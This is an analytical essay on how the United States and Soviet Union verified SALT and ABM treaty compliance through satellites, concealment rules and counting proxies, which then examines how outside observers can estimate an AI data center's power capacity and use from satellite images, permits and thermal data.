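A missing definition also caused the dispute over the Kamchatka radar. The ABM Treaty allowed such radars at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges. Shortly before the signing, the Americans gave the Soviets a list of the ranges they knew of, which left out Kamchatka. The Soviets neither confirmed nor corrected the list, and said national technical means would prevent any misunderstanding. When the new radar appeared in October 1975, American intelligence identified it correctly. But a similar, older radar had been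 there when the treaty was signed, so Kamchatka arguably already counted as a range. The two governments settled the matter by agreeing that the Soviet Union had two test ranges, Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, and clarifying how a party could establish another. An agreed list in 1972 would probably have prevented the dispute.

### Submarine launchers and late dismantling

The Soviets could have up to 950 missile launchers on submarines, but for each one beyond 740 they had to dismantle an older launcher. Under procedures the commission completed in 1974, they had to start dismantling the older launcher when the new submarine left port for sea trials and finish within four months. Both governments reported their progress on the first day of each commission session.

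Before one of these reports in 1975, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets would declare six launchers above 740, but they declared 23. McCrory told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that his colleagues had warned that one more submarine might have begun its trials, and that they later confirmed the Soviet figure. The excess was not a violation because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers. The Soviet declaration corrected the American estimate, which was 17 too low, but the Americans could trust the correction only because they had their own means of checking it.

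In early 1976 the Soviets had 51 old launchers to dismantle, and American officials saw that they would probably miss the deadline. Before the United States could raise the matter, the Soviets admitted that 41 were late. They promised to finish by June 1 and agreed to an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then.

The State Department reported that the Soviets kept both promises. But the columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that they had not finished the dismantling until October and had lied about it in June. Senator Church read the column at the hearing and asked the witnesses to respond. The executive branch deleted much of their answers, but McCrory distinguished between completing every step of the dismantling and destroying a launcher's ability to fire. The Soviets may therefore have put the launchers out of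 action by June and left some of the required work until later.

Graybeal called the delay the only clear Soviet violation of the commission's procedures he knew of, and he knew of no other clear Soviet violation. McCrory had no evidence that the Soviets had ever exceeded the number of operational launchers allowed by the Interim Agreement. Senator Muskie asked whether breaking the procedures was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory left that question to the lawyers. Graybeal said the procedures were as legally binding as any other international agreement, but he thought the CIA was wasting resources by checking every detail of sites that were almost completely dismantled.

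Stoertz, the senior CIA official, believed the admission was difficult for the Soviets and must have been approved at the highest level. The Soviets probably expected the Americans to notice the unfinished sites, and so would have had a reason to speak first. If so, observation influenced Soviet behavior before anyone had asked a question. The witnesses offered no Soviet evidence for this.

### The retired American launchers

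The United States had taken its Atlas and Titan I missiles out of service by the end of 1966, leaving 177 empty launchers. In February 1975 the Soviets complained that the United States had dismantled these launchers so little that it could restore them faster than it could build new ones. The new procedures prohibited a party from leaving launchers it was dismantling in that condition.

The Americans replied that neither the Interim Agreement nor the procedures covered launchers retired years earlier. According to the paper that Connor relayed, all but five of the sites had been salvaged, with their lids and doors welded shut. More than 85 percent belonged to private owners or were leased to state and local governments.

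Graybeal dismissed the complaint as a way to keep the score even. He said the Soviets could find out from county records that someone was using a silo as a house or a bar, or could walk up to it. Buchheim agreed, but said the Soviets would insist on checking by national technical means and never admit that a treaty could be verified by reading *Time* magazine.

Buchheim was more sympathetic to the Soviet complaint than Graybeal. He acknowledged that some of the launchers were largely intact, and said Americans saw nothing wrong with this "because we are the good guys". The United States had demanded rigorous dismantling from the Soviets but had not applied the same standard to its own launchers. Facts and photographs could show that the sites were harmless, but they did not answer the complaint about unequal treatment. SALT II finally settled the issue by exempting all 177 launchers.

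### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The most serious dispute of the 1980s was over a large radar that the Soviets were building near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the options that American agencies prepared for the commission session beginning on October 9, 1985, while the dispute was still unresolved. The agencies disagreed about much of the agenda, but all of them considered the radar a violation of the ABM Treaty.

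The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward. Large radars take much longer to build than many other parts of a missile defense. A country that already had them in the interior could add the rest and have a nationwide defense before its opponent could react.

The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar would track objects in space, a use that the treaty's agreed statement on large radars exempted. They argued on technical grounds that it could not provide early warning or guide a missile defense, and said that no one could judge it before it began to operate. The Americans considered the explanation implausible. In a February 1985 report to Congress, President Reagan based the finding of a violation on the radar's "siting, orientation, and capability". The United States demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar, and they replied that this was "out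 of the question".

The Soviet argument about timing was weak, because waiting until a radar was operating would have defeated the purpose of restricting its location. The claim about the radar's use was harder to refute, because the exemption depended on what the radar was for. Its design and the direction it faced could make one purpose much more likely than another, but American analysts had to infer the purpose from an unfinished building. When the Soviets questioned the American radar on Shemya, the United States had itself cited space tracking and national technical means, along with early warning. But Shemya is an island at the western end of Alaska, where the treaty permitted early-warning radars.

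*Technology and politics*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that judging whether a state has broken an agreement is partly subjective and depends on the political atmosphere. This helps explain why two governments could keep disagreeing about a building whose existence neither denied, though it does not make every explanation equally believable.

By the autumn of 1985 the Americans no longer expected to learn more about the radar through the commission. The agencies recommended that their commissioner repeat the president's finding, press for dismantling and avoid detailed technical discussion of the Soviet claim that the radar was for space tracking. They also advised him not to renew an earlier offer of expert talks. If the Soviets had no significant new information, he could stop discussing the radar for the rest of the session.

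The CIA document also shows how secrecy could make a question harder to answer. The ABM Treaty prohibited systems for rapidly reloading launchers, and Soviet tests in 1983 had made the Americans suspicious. The director of central intelligence did not want to give the Soviets the dates of the tests, arguing that their test personnel must know which ones the Americans meant. Withholding the dates protected American sources. A government that had broken the rule would probably understand the question without them, but one that believed it had complied might not know which test to explain.

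The agencies disagreed about whether to pursue the matter. The State Department, the arms control agency and the American commissioner saw nothing to gain, since the Soviets had not repeated the activity and already knew of the concern. The Defense Department's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep pursuing it. The civilian leaders feared that silence would suggest the United States had accepted Soviet claims of innocence.

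### The case against the commission

In his articles, Melvin Laird made the strongest claim about Soviet conduct. Senator Percy summarized one of them as claiming incontrovertible evidence that the Soviets had violated the treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously". Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Laird's December 1977 article had stretched the facts considerably, though he found a more recent one much fairer.

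The Heritage Foundation's argument did not depend on proving violations. It thought American officials paid too much attention to whether each Soviet action was legal and too little to what the whole pattern revealed about Soviet intentions. It argued that the Soviets had deliberately left undefined in the agreements exactly the terms that would have limited weapons they were developing. The SS-19 fits this argument well. Graybeal, who defended the commission, also believed the Soviets had refused a definition because they knew what they were going to build.

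Heritage also argued that questions came too late. The Soviets had used the SA-5 radar in more than a dozen missile tests before the Americans objected, and Heritage thought those tests had given them the data they wanted. In 1985 the Reagan administration took a similar view of a new Soviet missile, the SS-X-25. The agencies in the CIA document recommended telling the Soviets that developing the missile was an irreversible violation, because their engineers could not unlearn what it had taught them. A tested missile design remains useful after the tests stop, unlike a net over a silo, which does no further harm once it is removed. This is a serious objection to counting a case as settled because the activity stopped.

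Some of the other accusations were weaker. Heritage complained that the Soviets had 64 modern missile submarines, two more than the Interim Agreement allowed, and quoted Defense Secretary Laird's 1972 statement that exceeding 62 would violate the agreement's intent. The Carter administration replied that the extra submarines did not count because they had not yet begun sea trials. Here, too, the two sides agreed on what was visible but disagreed about the counting rule.

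Heritage was also unconvinced that burning gas pipelines explained the suspected attacks on an American satellite in 1975. It cited a report in *Aviation Week* that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as that from a missile launch or a fire, and that weather satellite images showed no natural source for it. But the report appeared in December 1975, before the Defense Department announced the results of its analysis. The government did not publish the underlying measurements, so outsiders could not tell which account was better.

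In February 1985 the Reagan administration reported that Soviet radar construction, missile-defense tests and work on possibly mobile equipment, taken together, suggested that the Soviets might be preparing a defense of their whole territory. Judging the activities together made sense, because a government could prepare such a defense through steps that each had an innocent explanation. But it also made the charge very hard to answer, since explaining any one activity would leave the overall suspicion in place.

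### The case for it

Buchheim's written answer to senators was much more favorable. He said that in every case either the Soviets had stopped the practice or new information had relieved American concerns, and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. His summary does not fit the SS-19. The Soviets went on deploying the missile, and the United States learned nothing reassuring about it but negotiated a new limit that accommodated it.

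Graybeal knew of no Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty or the Interim Agreement themselves, apart from the late work under the commission's procedures. He doubted that the Soviets would sign an agreement that they planned to break, or one that they could keep only by giving up their military aims. A government that cheated risked political damage if it was caught, and if it could not test its weapons properly, it had to accept delays, extra expense and less reliable weapons. This is a good argument about large violations, but it applies less well to a government that chooses flexible wording in advance and then uses all the room it has.

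The Defense Department also argued, in the paper that Connor relayed, that the president had avoided a possible diplomatic confrontation by asking early about the new silos and the increase in concealment. The department did not consider either one a violation, but thought either might have become a substantial threat if no one had objected. Its argument is plausible, especially for concealment, which stopped expanding in early 1975 while the commission was discussing it. But no one can know what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had stayed silent.

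### How much did independent observation explain?

Every question the Americans raised came from independent observation, which also let them check afterward whether an activity had stopped. But they could not ask about violations their instruments missed, so we cannot tell from the list of their questions how often the Soviets cheated without being detected.

Observation alone does not explain why some questions were settled and others were not. The United States could see the radar at Krasnoyarsk but made no progress on it in the commission. Giving way would have required much more of the Soviets than it had in earlier disputes, since they would have had to tear down a large radar.

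Privacy probably helped in the 1970s, when the Soviets could end an activity without admitting publicly that it had been wrong. By 1985 President Reagan had published his finding on Krasnoyarsk, and the American commissioner was to repeat it in private. The publicity would have made a quiet concession harder. But privacy had not settled the SS-19 dispute in the commission, where the Soviets could say that no rule prohibited the missile.

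The governments' willingness to keep the agreements also mattered. Graybeal expected the Soviets to work hard to clear up doubts as long as they believed SALT served their interests. The same condition applied to the United States, where officials in 1985 disagreed about whether to strengthen agreements they might soon abandon.

A dispute over Bison bombers shows the difference this made. The Soviets said they had converted some of these aircraft into tankers, which would not count toward the SALT II limit. American intelligence accepted this for a small number but believed that others were still bombers. According to the CIA document, the State Department wanted to negotiate procedures for dismantling and converting bombers, which might have forced the Soviets to destroy up to 30 Bisons or an equal number of other weapons. The Defense Department's civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs objected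 that the procedures would not settle which aircraft were bombers, and might signal that the United States meant to observe SALT II for years despite Soviet violations. Better evidence about the aircraft would have answered only the first objection.

Relations were poor in 1985, but the United States and the Soviet Union could still solve a narrow problem when they agreed on the wording. The Americans had repeatedly seen the Soviets operate air-defense and missile-defense equipment at the same time, which might help them adapt one for the other's purpose. In June the two governments signed a common understanding that restricted one of the three kinds of simultaneous operation the Americans had identified. By late September, only about three months later, American intelligence had seen no further case of that kind, but it was still seeing the other two.

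## What rules kept the evidence available?

The Soviet Union could have prevented many of the American questions in the commission by disabling satellites or covering its missile sites. In 1972 both governments promised to do neither. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that these promises and the commission itself were the main benefits of the first SALT agreements for monitoring. The negotiators also designed many of the limits around what each side could see, and by 1979 they had written detailed rules for counting from what was visible.

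### The two promises

Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972) protected a party's national technical means only if that party used them consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". Article XII and Article V of the Interim Agreement, in the text reprinted by the National Academies, both prohibited interference with those means and "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The promises therefore covered offensive missiles as well as missile defenses.

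Under the condition about international law, the first promise could cover satellites passing overhead, which both governments tolerated, but probably not an aircraft that entered Soviet airspace to take photographs.

The promise also restricted what a party did, not which weapons it owned. Some Americans alleged that the Soviets were breaking it by developing weapons to attack satellites. The State Department answered in a July 1979 report that the agreements did not prohibit developing such weapons. Using one against an American monitoring satellite would have been a breach, but the Soviets had not done so. The United States was therefore relying on Soviet restraint, which was probably reasonable in peacetime because the Soviets had satellites of their own to lose.

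Interference can also be accidental, as when a powerful transmitter drowns out a foreign receiver. The commission could discuss "unintended interference", so a government could report such a problem without accusing anyone.

The promise about concealment made an exception for "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", which neither party had to change. A factory that had always assembled missiles under a roof could go on doing so. Without the exception, almost any industrial building might have counted as concealment. But the exception also meant that anyone who wanted to object to a cover first had to know what had been normal in 1972.

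The United States had watched Soviet concealment both before and after the agreements, so it had a baseline. During 1974 it saw a substantial increase in concealment around strategic weapons programs. None of this prevented the Americans from checking compliance, but they feared that verification would suffer if the practice kept spreading. Complaining about the trend let them object before any single cover had hidden something important. The increase had apparently stopped by early 1975.

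### Shelters and a net

The Soviet Union also objected to covers used by the United States. From 1962 to 1972, crews building or modernizing Minuteman missile silos worked under shelters of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve of these stood over silos at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather. The Soviets said the shelters could count as deliberate concealment and should be removed. The Americans replied that the shelters were only there to keep out the weather.

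Both sides could have been right, since a shelter that protects workers from snow also blocks a satellite's view. The word "deliberate" meant that a violation depended on the purpose of a cover, which a photograph cannot show. The exception for current practices did little to help the Americans, because the large shelters came into use only after the agreements.

In early 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union confirmed that neither should cover missile silos with shelters that impeded verification, and the United States cut the size of its shelters by almost half. The Soviets said the smaller shelters still impeded verification. The Americans answered that they had always complied and did not need to do anything more.

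In November 1978, during the SALT II talks, the Soviets objected more specifically that the shelters made it harder to tell Minuteman II silos from Minuteman III silos. The Minuteman II had one warhead, while the Minuteman III could aim several at separate targets, and SALT II would set a separate limit on missiles like the Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979 but still denied that they had ever been deliberate concealment.

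The two sides then recorded in SALT II that neither would cover missile silos with shelters that impeded verification. Under this wording, a government could object to a shelter's effect without having to prove why the other side had put it up. SALT II also added "unintended impeding of verification" to the subjects the commission could discuss.

For other kinds of cover, the treaty still prohibited only deliberate concealment. An agreed statement defined this as measures carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification, which added little. A second, more useful statement allowed both sides to keep testing decoys and other devices for getting missiles past defenses. These devices are meant to mislead radars, so a government could otherwise have called them concealment.

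In the Soviet case, American intelligence saw a large net in early 1977 over a silo at a missile test range, where the Soviets were converting the launcher. The Americans argued that a net could hide a prohibited increase in the silo's size, and that covering a silo could reduce trust even if nothing improper was happening underneath. They first raised the issue in the SALT II talks, where the delegations were already discussing concealment. The Soviets said the Interim Agreement did not apply to the net, but later took it down.

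In both cases the government that had put up the cover denied any breach but eventually removed the cover. Neither government had to accept the other's reading of the rule. The rule gave each a recognized reason to complain, and removing a shelter or a net was far easier than stopping a weapons program.

### Limits that satellites could check

An unobstructed view is useful only if the treaty limits something visible. American planners had turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers around 1966 because a satellite could count silos but not missiles in a warehouse. Under a limit on launchers, however, a country could still keep spare missiles next to its silos and fire them in a second round. SALT II therefore prohibited systems for rapidly reloading silos and allowed no more than one missile per launcher at a launch site.

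The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the official text of SALT II, set an overall ceiling of 2,400 launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 in 1981. It set lower ceilings on the more dangerous weapons, including a limit of 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads. But a satellite could not see how many warheads a missile in a closed silo was carrying. The negotiators dealt with this and similar problems by using observable features as proxies for the properties they cared about.

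| What the negotiators wanted to limit | What the other side could observe | Rule in SALT II |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles ready to launch | Silos and submarines | Count the launchers |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | Test flights | After one such test, all launchers of that type count, except test and training launchers |
| Warheads on each existing type of land-based missile | Release maneuvers during tests | No more than the highest number tested by May 1, 1979 |
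| Long-range cruise missiles | Test flights | After one flight beyond 600 km, all missiles of that type count |
| Heavy bombers | Visible features of the aircraft | Similar aircraft are exempt only if they visibly cannot do a heavy bomber's job |

Counting by type overstates some forces. The Soviets had tested the SS-19 both with one warhead and with several, so every SS-19 launcher counted toward the lower ceiling whatever its missile carried. The parties agreed to count every launcher at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in the same way. A count under these rules may not match what is in the silos, but both governments can reach the same number without opening them. The error disadvantages the owner, because a single-warhead missile uses up part of the owner's allowance for more powerful ones.

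The rule on release maneuvers shows how closely the negotiators followed what instruments could detect. A missile with several warheads carries each one in a reentry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. The missile maneuvers before releasing each vehicle toward its target. SALT II limited the number of these maneuvers in a test, whether or not the missile released anything. A country could not test a missile with ten reentry vehicles, have it make two extra maneuvers, and claim that it had only ever carried ten.

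The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. The general rule would have allowed up to seven on each missile, but the United States separately promised not to test or deploy the Minuteman III with more than three. The Soviets would have had to rely partly on that promise, because they could watch later tests but could not see into the silos.

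The treaty also started counting weapons when they came into view. Launchers on a new submarine counted once it began sea trials. A bomber converted to carry long-range cruise missiles counted when it left the plant, and a silo being converted to a more restricted type counted as that type when the work first "definitely indicate[d]" what it would become. Each side could therefore have unfinished weapons indoors that did not yet count, though it promised not to have more under construction than a normal schedule required.

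Aircraft required finer distinctions, because a tanker and a bomber may have the same airframe. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type could be exempt from the limit if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features, such as a missing bomb bay, that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. A different coat of paint would not qualify. For some distinctions among existing bombers, however, the treaty required only that the aircraft look different from outside.

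The Soviets agreed to give 31 Bison tankers visible differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty never entered into force, and the two governments were still arguing about Bisons in 1985.

SALT II also closed the loophole in the Interim Agreement's rule on silo size by limiting any increase in a silo's internal volume to 32 percent.

These rules made the treaty long and technical, and each new one gave the intelligence agencies more to watch. Graybeal told the senators that a key question about SALT II was whether it placed too great a burden on American monitoring. Limits that depended on test flights were easier to defend, because a country that wants a reliable missile normally has to test it. The State Department used this argument about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could not reach the 48 contiguous states from its likely bases. The Soviets could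 have extended its range by lightening the payload or adding a rocket stage, but the department was confident that American instruments would detect the long-range tests either change would require.

### Telemetry

Some of SALT II's limits applied to properties that no photograph could show. Each side could test and deploy one new type of light land-based missile. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant from existing ones. It also counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent, with exceptions for missiles that carried fewer warheads or less fuel. The Americans used a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms for their own new missile, and 5 percent of that is only 180 kilograms.

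A missile transmits telemetry, including data on its position, speed and engines, which its engineers need because they cannot expect to recover it intact. A foreign government that picks up the signal can use it to estimate the missile's performance, especially its throw-weight, which indicates how large its warheads could be.

The country testing the missile can encrypt the signal so that its own engineers can still read all of it, while foreign analysts can record it but not read it. Encryption does not affect the satellites and receivers, so the promise of non-interference does not clearly cover it, and it is closer to concealment.

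Articles in the American press had accused the Soviets of violating the Interim Agreement by encoding telemetry. The State Department replied in its 1979 report that encoding would be a breach only if it impeded verification of the agreement's terms, which the United States did not think had happened. This was plausible, because the Interim Agreement mainly limited launchers, which satellites could count without telemetry. The same encoding could have hidden much more under SALT II, which limited missile weights.

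According to the department, SALT II prohibited either party from deliberately denying telemetric information when this impeded verification of the treaty. Both could therefore still encrypt data that had no bearing on the limits, but the treaty did not specify which data the other side needed.

American negotiators left this out on purpose, and Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they had been smart to do so. A missile sends its data over several channels. If the Americans had listed the channels they needed, they would have revealed which signals they relied on and something about how they analyzed them. Soviet engineers could then have encrypted everything else. Graybeal also thought a precise definition would encourage the Soviets to design around it, while general wording would let the Americans challenge practices they had not foreseen. He liked the vague phrase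 "tested in an ABM mode" for the same reason.

His argument is stronger for the negotiation than for what would come afterward. Whether encrypting a particular channel impedes verification depends on what else the other side can observe, which it keeps secret, so a Soviet official who wanted to comply would have had to guess. An American commissioner who wanted to complain would have had to explain, at least roughly, what his government could no longer check, and so disclose some of what the negotiators had avoided saying. Graybeal warned against this "slippery slope" of disclosure. The vague wording probably only postponed the problem.

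The treaty also gave the Americans little warning of Soviet tests. Each party had to announce launches of land-based intercontinental missiles in advance, except for single launches from a test range that would stay within its own territory. A single Soviet test to the Kamchatka Peninsula would have been exempt because the missile stayed within the country, but long flights from the American ranges in California and Florida had to go out over the ocean and would have required notice. The Americans would therefore still have needed to keep their receivers ready.

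### Monitoring after New START

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended SALT II's chances in the Senate, but *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) says that both countries observed the treaty's provisions until 1986 without on-site inspections. This is generous to the Soviets, since the Reagan administration was already accusing them of violations in 1985. The paper also says that both SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections of declared facilities, but the text of SALT II contains no such provision. Correcting this mistake would make SALT an even better precedent for the paper's proposal to return to monitoring nuclear weapons from a distance.

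They made the proposal because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire. It had combined observation from outside with inspections, notifications and exchanges of data. Russia had suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections, and by November 2025 the two countries had stopped exchanging the treaty's notifications. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty's terms did not allow a further extension, and it expired in February 2026.

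In late 2025 each country had slightly more than 1,700 deployed warheads. Morić and Korda warned that without limits these numbers might double within a few years, because both countries could load more warheads onto their existing missiles.

Neither country needs a treaty to fly satellites, but a promise not to interfere with them expires with the treaty that contains it unless the parties renew it elsewhere. Without agreed ceilings, an observer can still count the other side's weapons but has no limit to compare the count against. In late 2025, the two countries were still notifying each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

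Morić and Korda call their alternative "cooperative technical means". The two countries would keep New START's central limits, resume notifications and data exchanges, and promise again not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also expose weapons to satellites passing overhead. The plan would restore three conditions on which SALT had depended: protection for the instruments, objects that the instruments could detect, and agreed rules for counting those objects. An agreement on data centers would need its own versions of all three.

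Better satellites make this more practical than it would have been in 1979. Governments and private companies now operate many more of them, and some use radar, which produces images at night and through cloud. The two researchers think it is nearly impossible to hide the construction of many silos. Satellites can also observe bombers at air bases, submarines in port and mobile launchers at their garrisons. Visible codes painted on bombers and mobile launchers would help observers avoid counting the same one twice.

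A party would show whether a silo held a missile by opening the silo door as a satellite passed over. Warheads are harder to count. The parties could use a counting rule, such as New START's, which counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead regardless of its actual load. They could also uncover the reentry vehicles on selected missiles during a scheduled satellite pass. Satellite images could show how many vehicles a missile carried, but not whether each contained a nuclear warhead or was a decoy, so the count would give only the maximum number of warheads on that missile at that moment.

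The owner could also add warheads after the satellite had passed. Morić and Korda suggest using radar satellites to look for unexplained traffic around storage sites, which might reveal warheads being moved. This would make cheating riskier, though an observer who saw trucks leaving a depot would still have to work out what they carried. The researchers do not claim to have removed this uncertainty, but they argue that their plan would be easier to negotiate than inspections and would still expose a large buildup.

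They would accept an informal arrangement instead of a treaty, partly because it might attract other nuclear states, including China. Commercial images could help countries with few satellites of their own, but only if the companies kept selling them.

SALT II had already allowed for cooperative measures to help the other side distinguish one kind of aircraft from another. But most of the earlier promises only required a government to refrain from doing something, such as jamming a receiver or covering a silo. Under the new plan, it would have to open doors and uncover missiles repeatedly, and it could stop whenever relations deteriorated, as Russia did when it suspended participation in New START. If it stopped, the other side's satellites would still show the silos, air bases and submarine ports, but no longer which silos held missiles or how many reentry vehicles each missile carried.

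## What can an outside observer learn about a data center and its power use?

From above, a large AI data center is a wide, flat-roofed building surrounded by machinery that supplies power and removes heat. A satellite can't photograph the chips inside, but it can photograph the fans, transformers and generators they depend on. An analyst can use these to estimate how much electricity the building can draw, and from that, roughly how many chips it could run. The SALT negotiators similarly used silos as a proxy for missiles.

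Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the most detailed public account of such estimates, explains how the research institute builds its database of large AI data centers from commercial satellite images, permits and company statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes each visible feature and compares images of two sites with what companies and officials had announced. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not independent.

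### Construction and cooling

Satellites record construction well because it changes a large area and takes many months. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, and anyone can use the images for free. Each pixel is ten meters wide, which is enough to show cleared ground and new roofs. To identify equipment, analysts need commercial images with pixels 50 centimeters wide or less, and each image can cost thousands of dollars. Cloud or smoke can obscure the site in either kind of image.

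A series of satellite images lets an observer roughly date each stage of construction, from clearing the land to installing the cooling equipment. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how the owner plans to arrange the racks of computers. After that, an observer can recover this information only if a satellite happened to photograph the site before it was covered.

The data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, shows how images can test a company's claims. In October 2024 the builder, Khazna, announced a 100 MW site and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from April 3 showed that workers had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledged that Khazna might have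 meant something else by "steel structures", so despite the clear photographs, the accusation depended partly on what the phrase meant.

A data hall can look like a warehouse, although a warehouse usually has trucks and loading bays. Analysts therefore normally start with a location from the news, a permit or a company announcement, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Small data centers inside existing buildings may show none of these.

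Cooling is the most useful of the three for estimating capacity. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the computers can draw for long. Air-cooled chillers look like rows of boxes with many small fans, and counting the fans requires images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or smaller. Cooling towers have fewer, much larger fans. Because the equipment stays in place, an analyst needs a new image only when the owner may have added to it.

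The method fails when the cooling equipment is out of sight or the analyst misidentifies it. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts. That was far too much for a building of that size, which exposed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

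Cooling equipment indicates how much power a building could use, and satellite images sometimes also show whether the building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. In June 2025, analysts judged that one building there was operating, because some of its fans had left colored traces in the image. Satellite cameras record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in more than one place. In March 2026, the analysts saw water vapor above this building but none above a second one, where a crane was still standing. By May 12, they could also see moving fans at the second building and cars outside. The second building could have reached full operation at any point in the roughly two months between those images.

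### Substations and generators

A substation receives electricity from the grid and changes its voltage for the data center. In the United States it is usually an open gray lot with transformers and steel frames. In China and the Emirates it may be inside a building, so an observer sees only the cables, which some sites bury. Even an open substation may serve other customers nearby.

A substation's size gives a rough idea of how much power it can deliver. At Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. A later image showed another of about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also deliver about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announced plans for another 150 MW. But this was an easy test, because the announcement came before the image and the analyst could compare the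 new substation with a neighboring one of known capacity.

Some sites generate their own power with gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks and usually stand in neat rows. Smaller diesel generators, housed in long boxes without fans, provide backup power. American air-quality permits often list the number and capacity of the backup generators, and owners often install enough to run the whole site. But at the largest AI data centers, backup capacity is increasingly often well below the power the site can draw, so estimates based on it would be too low.

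### Heat from running equipment

An ordinary photograph can show how many turbines a site has but usually not how many are running. For example, in the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, arranged a flight over xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis and published photographs of 35 gas turbines, according to its *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 of the 35 were in use.

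The center arranged a second flight that April and used a thermal camera. According to Gas Outlook, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. After the center threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines it had no permit application for, and in July the county approved the other 15. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines. The center had refuted a specific public claim without access to the site, and someone with an ordinary satellite image could later check that the number of turbines had fallen.

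A similar dispute followed in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had placed 27 turbines to power its second data center, Colossus 2. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes drone footage from late January 2026 that showed 15 of them running without permits. Public records showed that 18 had run at some time since November, so a single thermal image could have missed a few that ran on other days.

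The footage didn't settle whether xAI had broken the law. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had just repeated that such turbines need permits, but Mississippi's regulators replied that state law exempted these because they stood on trailers and were therefore portable. As with the SA-5 radar, everyone could agree on what the equipment was doing and still disagree about whether a rule prohibited it.

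The legal group took its thermal images with a handheld camera in an airplane, and the reporters took theirs with a drone, according to Floodlight's *Inside the reporting*. A foreign government could not legally do either over another country's territory without permission. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite in orbit since March 30, 2026, takes images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is probably detailed enough to show useful signs of activity at buildings and other equipment, but leaves the testing to future research. Military satellites may do better, though their performance is secret. Public evidence shows that thermal images can reveal which machines are running, but nobody has yet shown publicly that a satellite can do this reliably at a data center.

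### Demand on the grid

Electricity consumption would show how heavily a data center is being used more directly than a photograph could. According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A utility's meter can record changes in consumption continuously, while a satellite can photograph the site only when it passes over.

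A foreign government doesn't normally have access to a data center's electricity meter. The public knew that Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW in May 2025 only because the local utility said so. Grid data obtained through espionage would still leave out any power the site generated itself. A meter at a shared substation would include other customers, so an analyst would have to work out how much of the load belonged to the data center.

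### From fans to megawatts

To turn a photograph into an estimate, Epoch AI first calculates how much heat each cooling unit can remove. The calculation uses the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, and the researchers based it on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they apply two formulas:

- IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
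- Total facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness (PUE)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. Cooling adds overhead because lighting and power supplies also produce heat. Peak PUE is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. The researchers assume it is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better information. The same site can therefore have two correct capacity figures that differ by 20 to 40 percent, and an agreement that set a limit in megawatts would have to specify which one applied.

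At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

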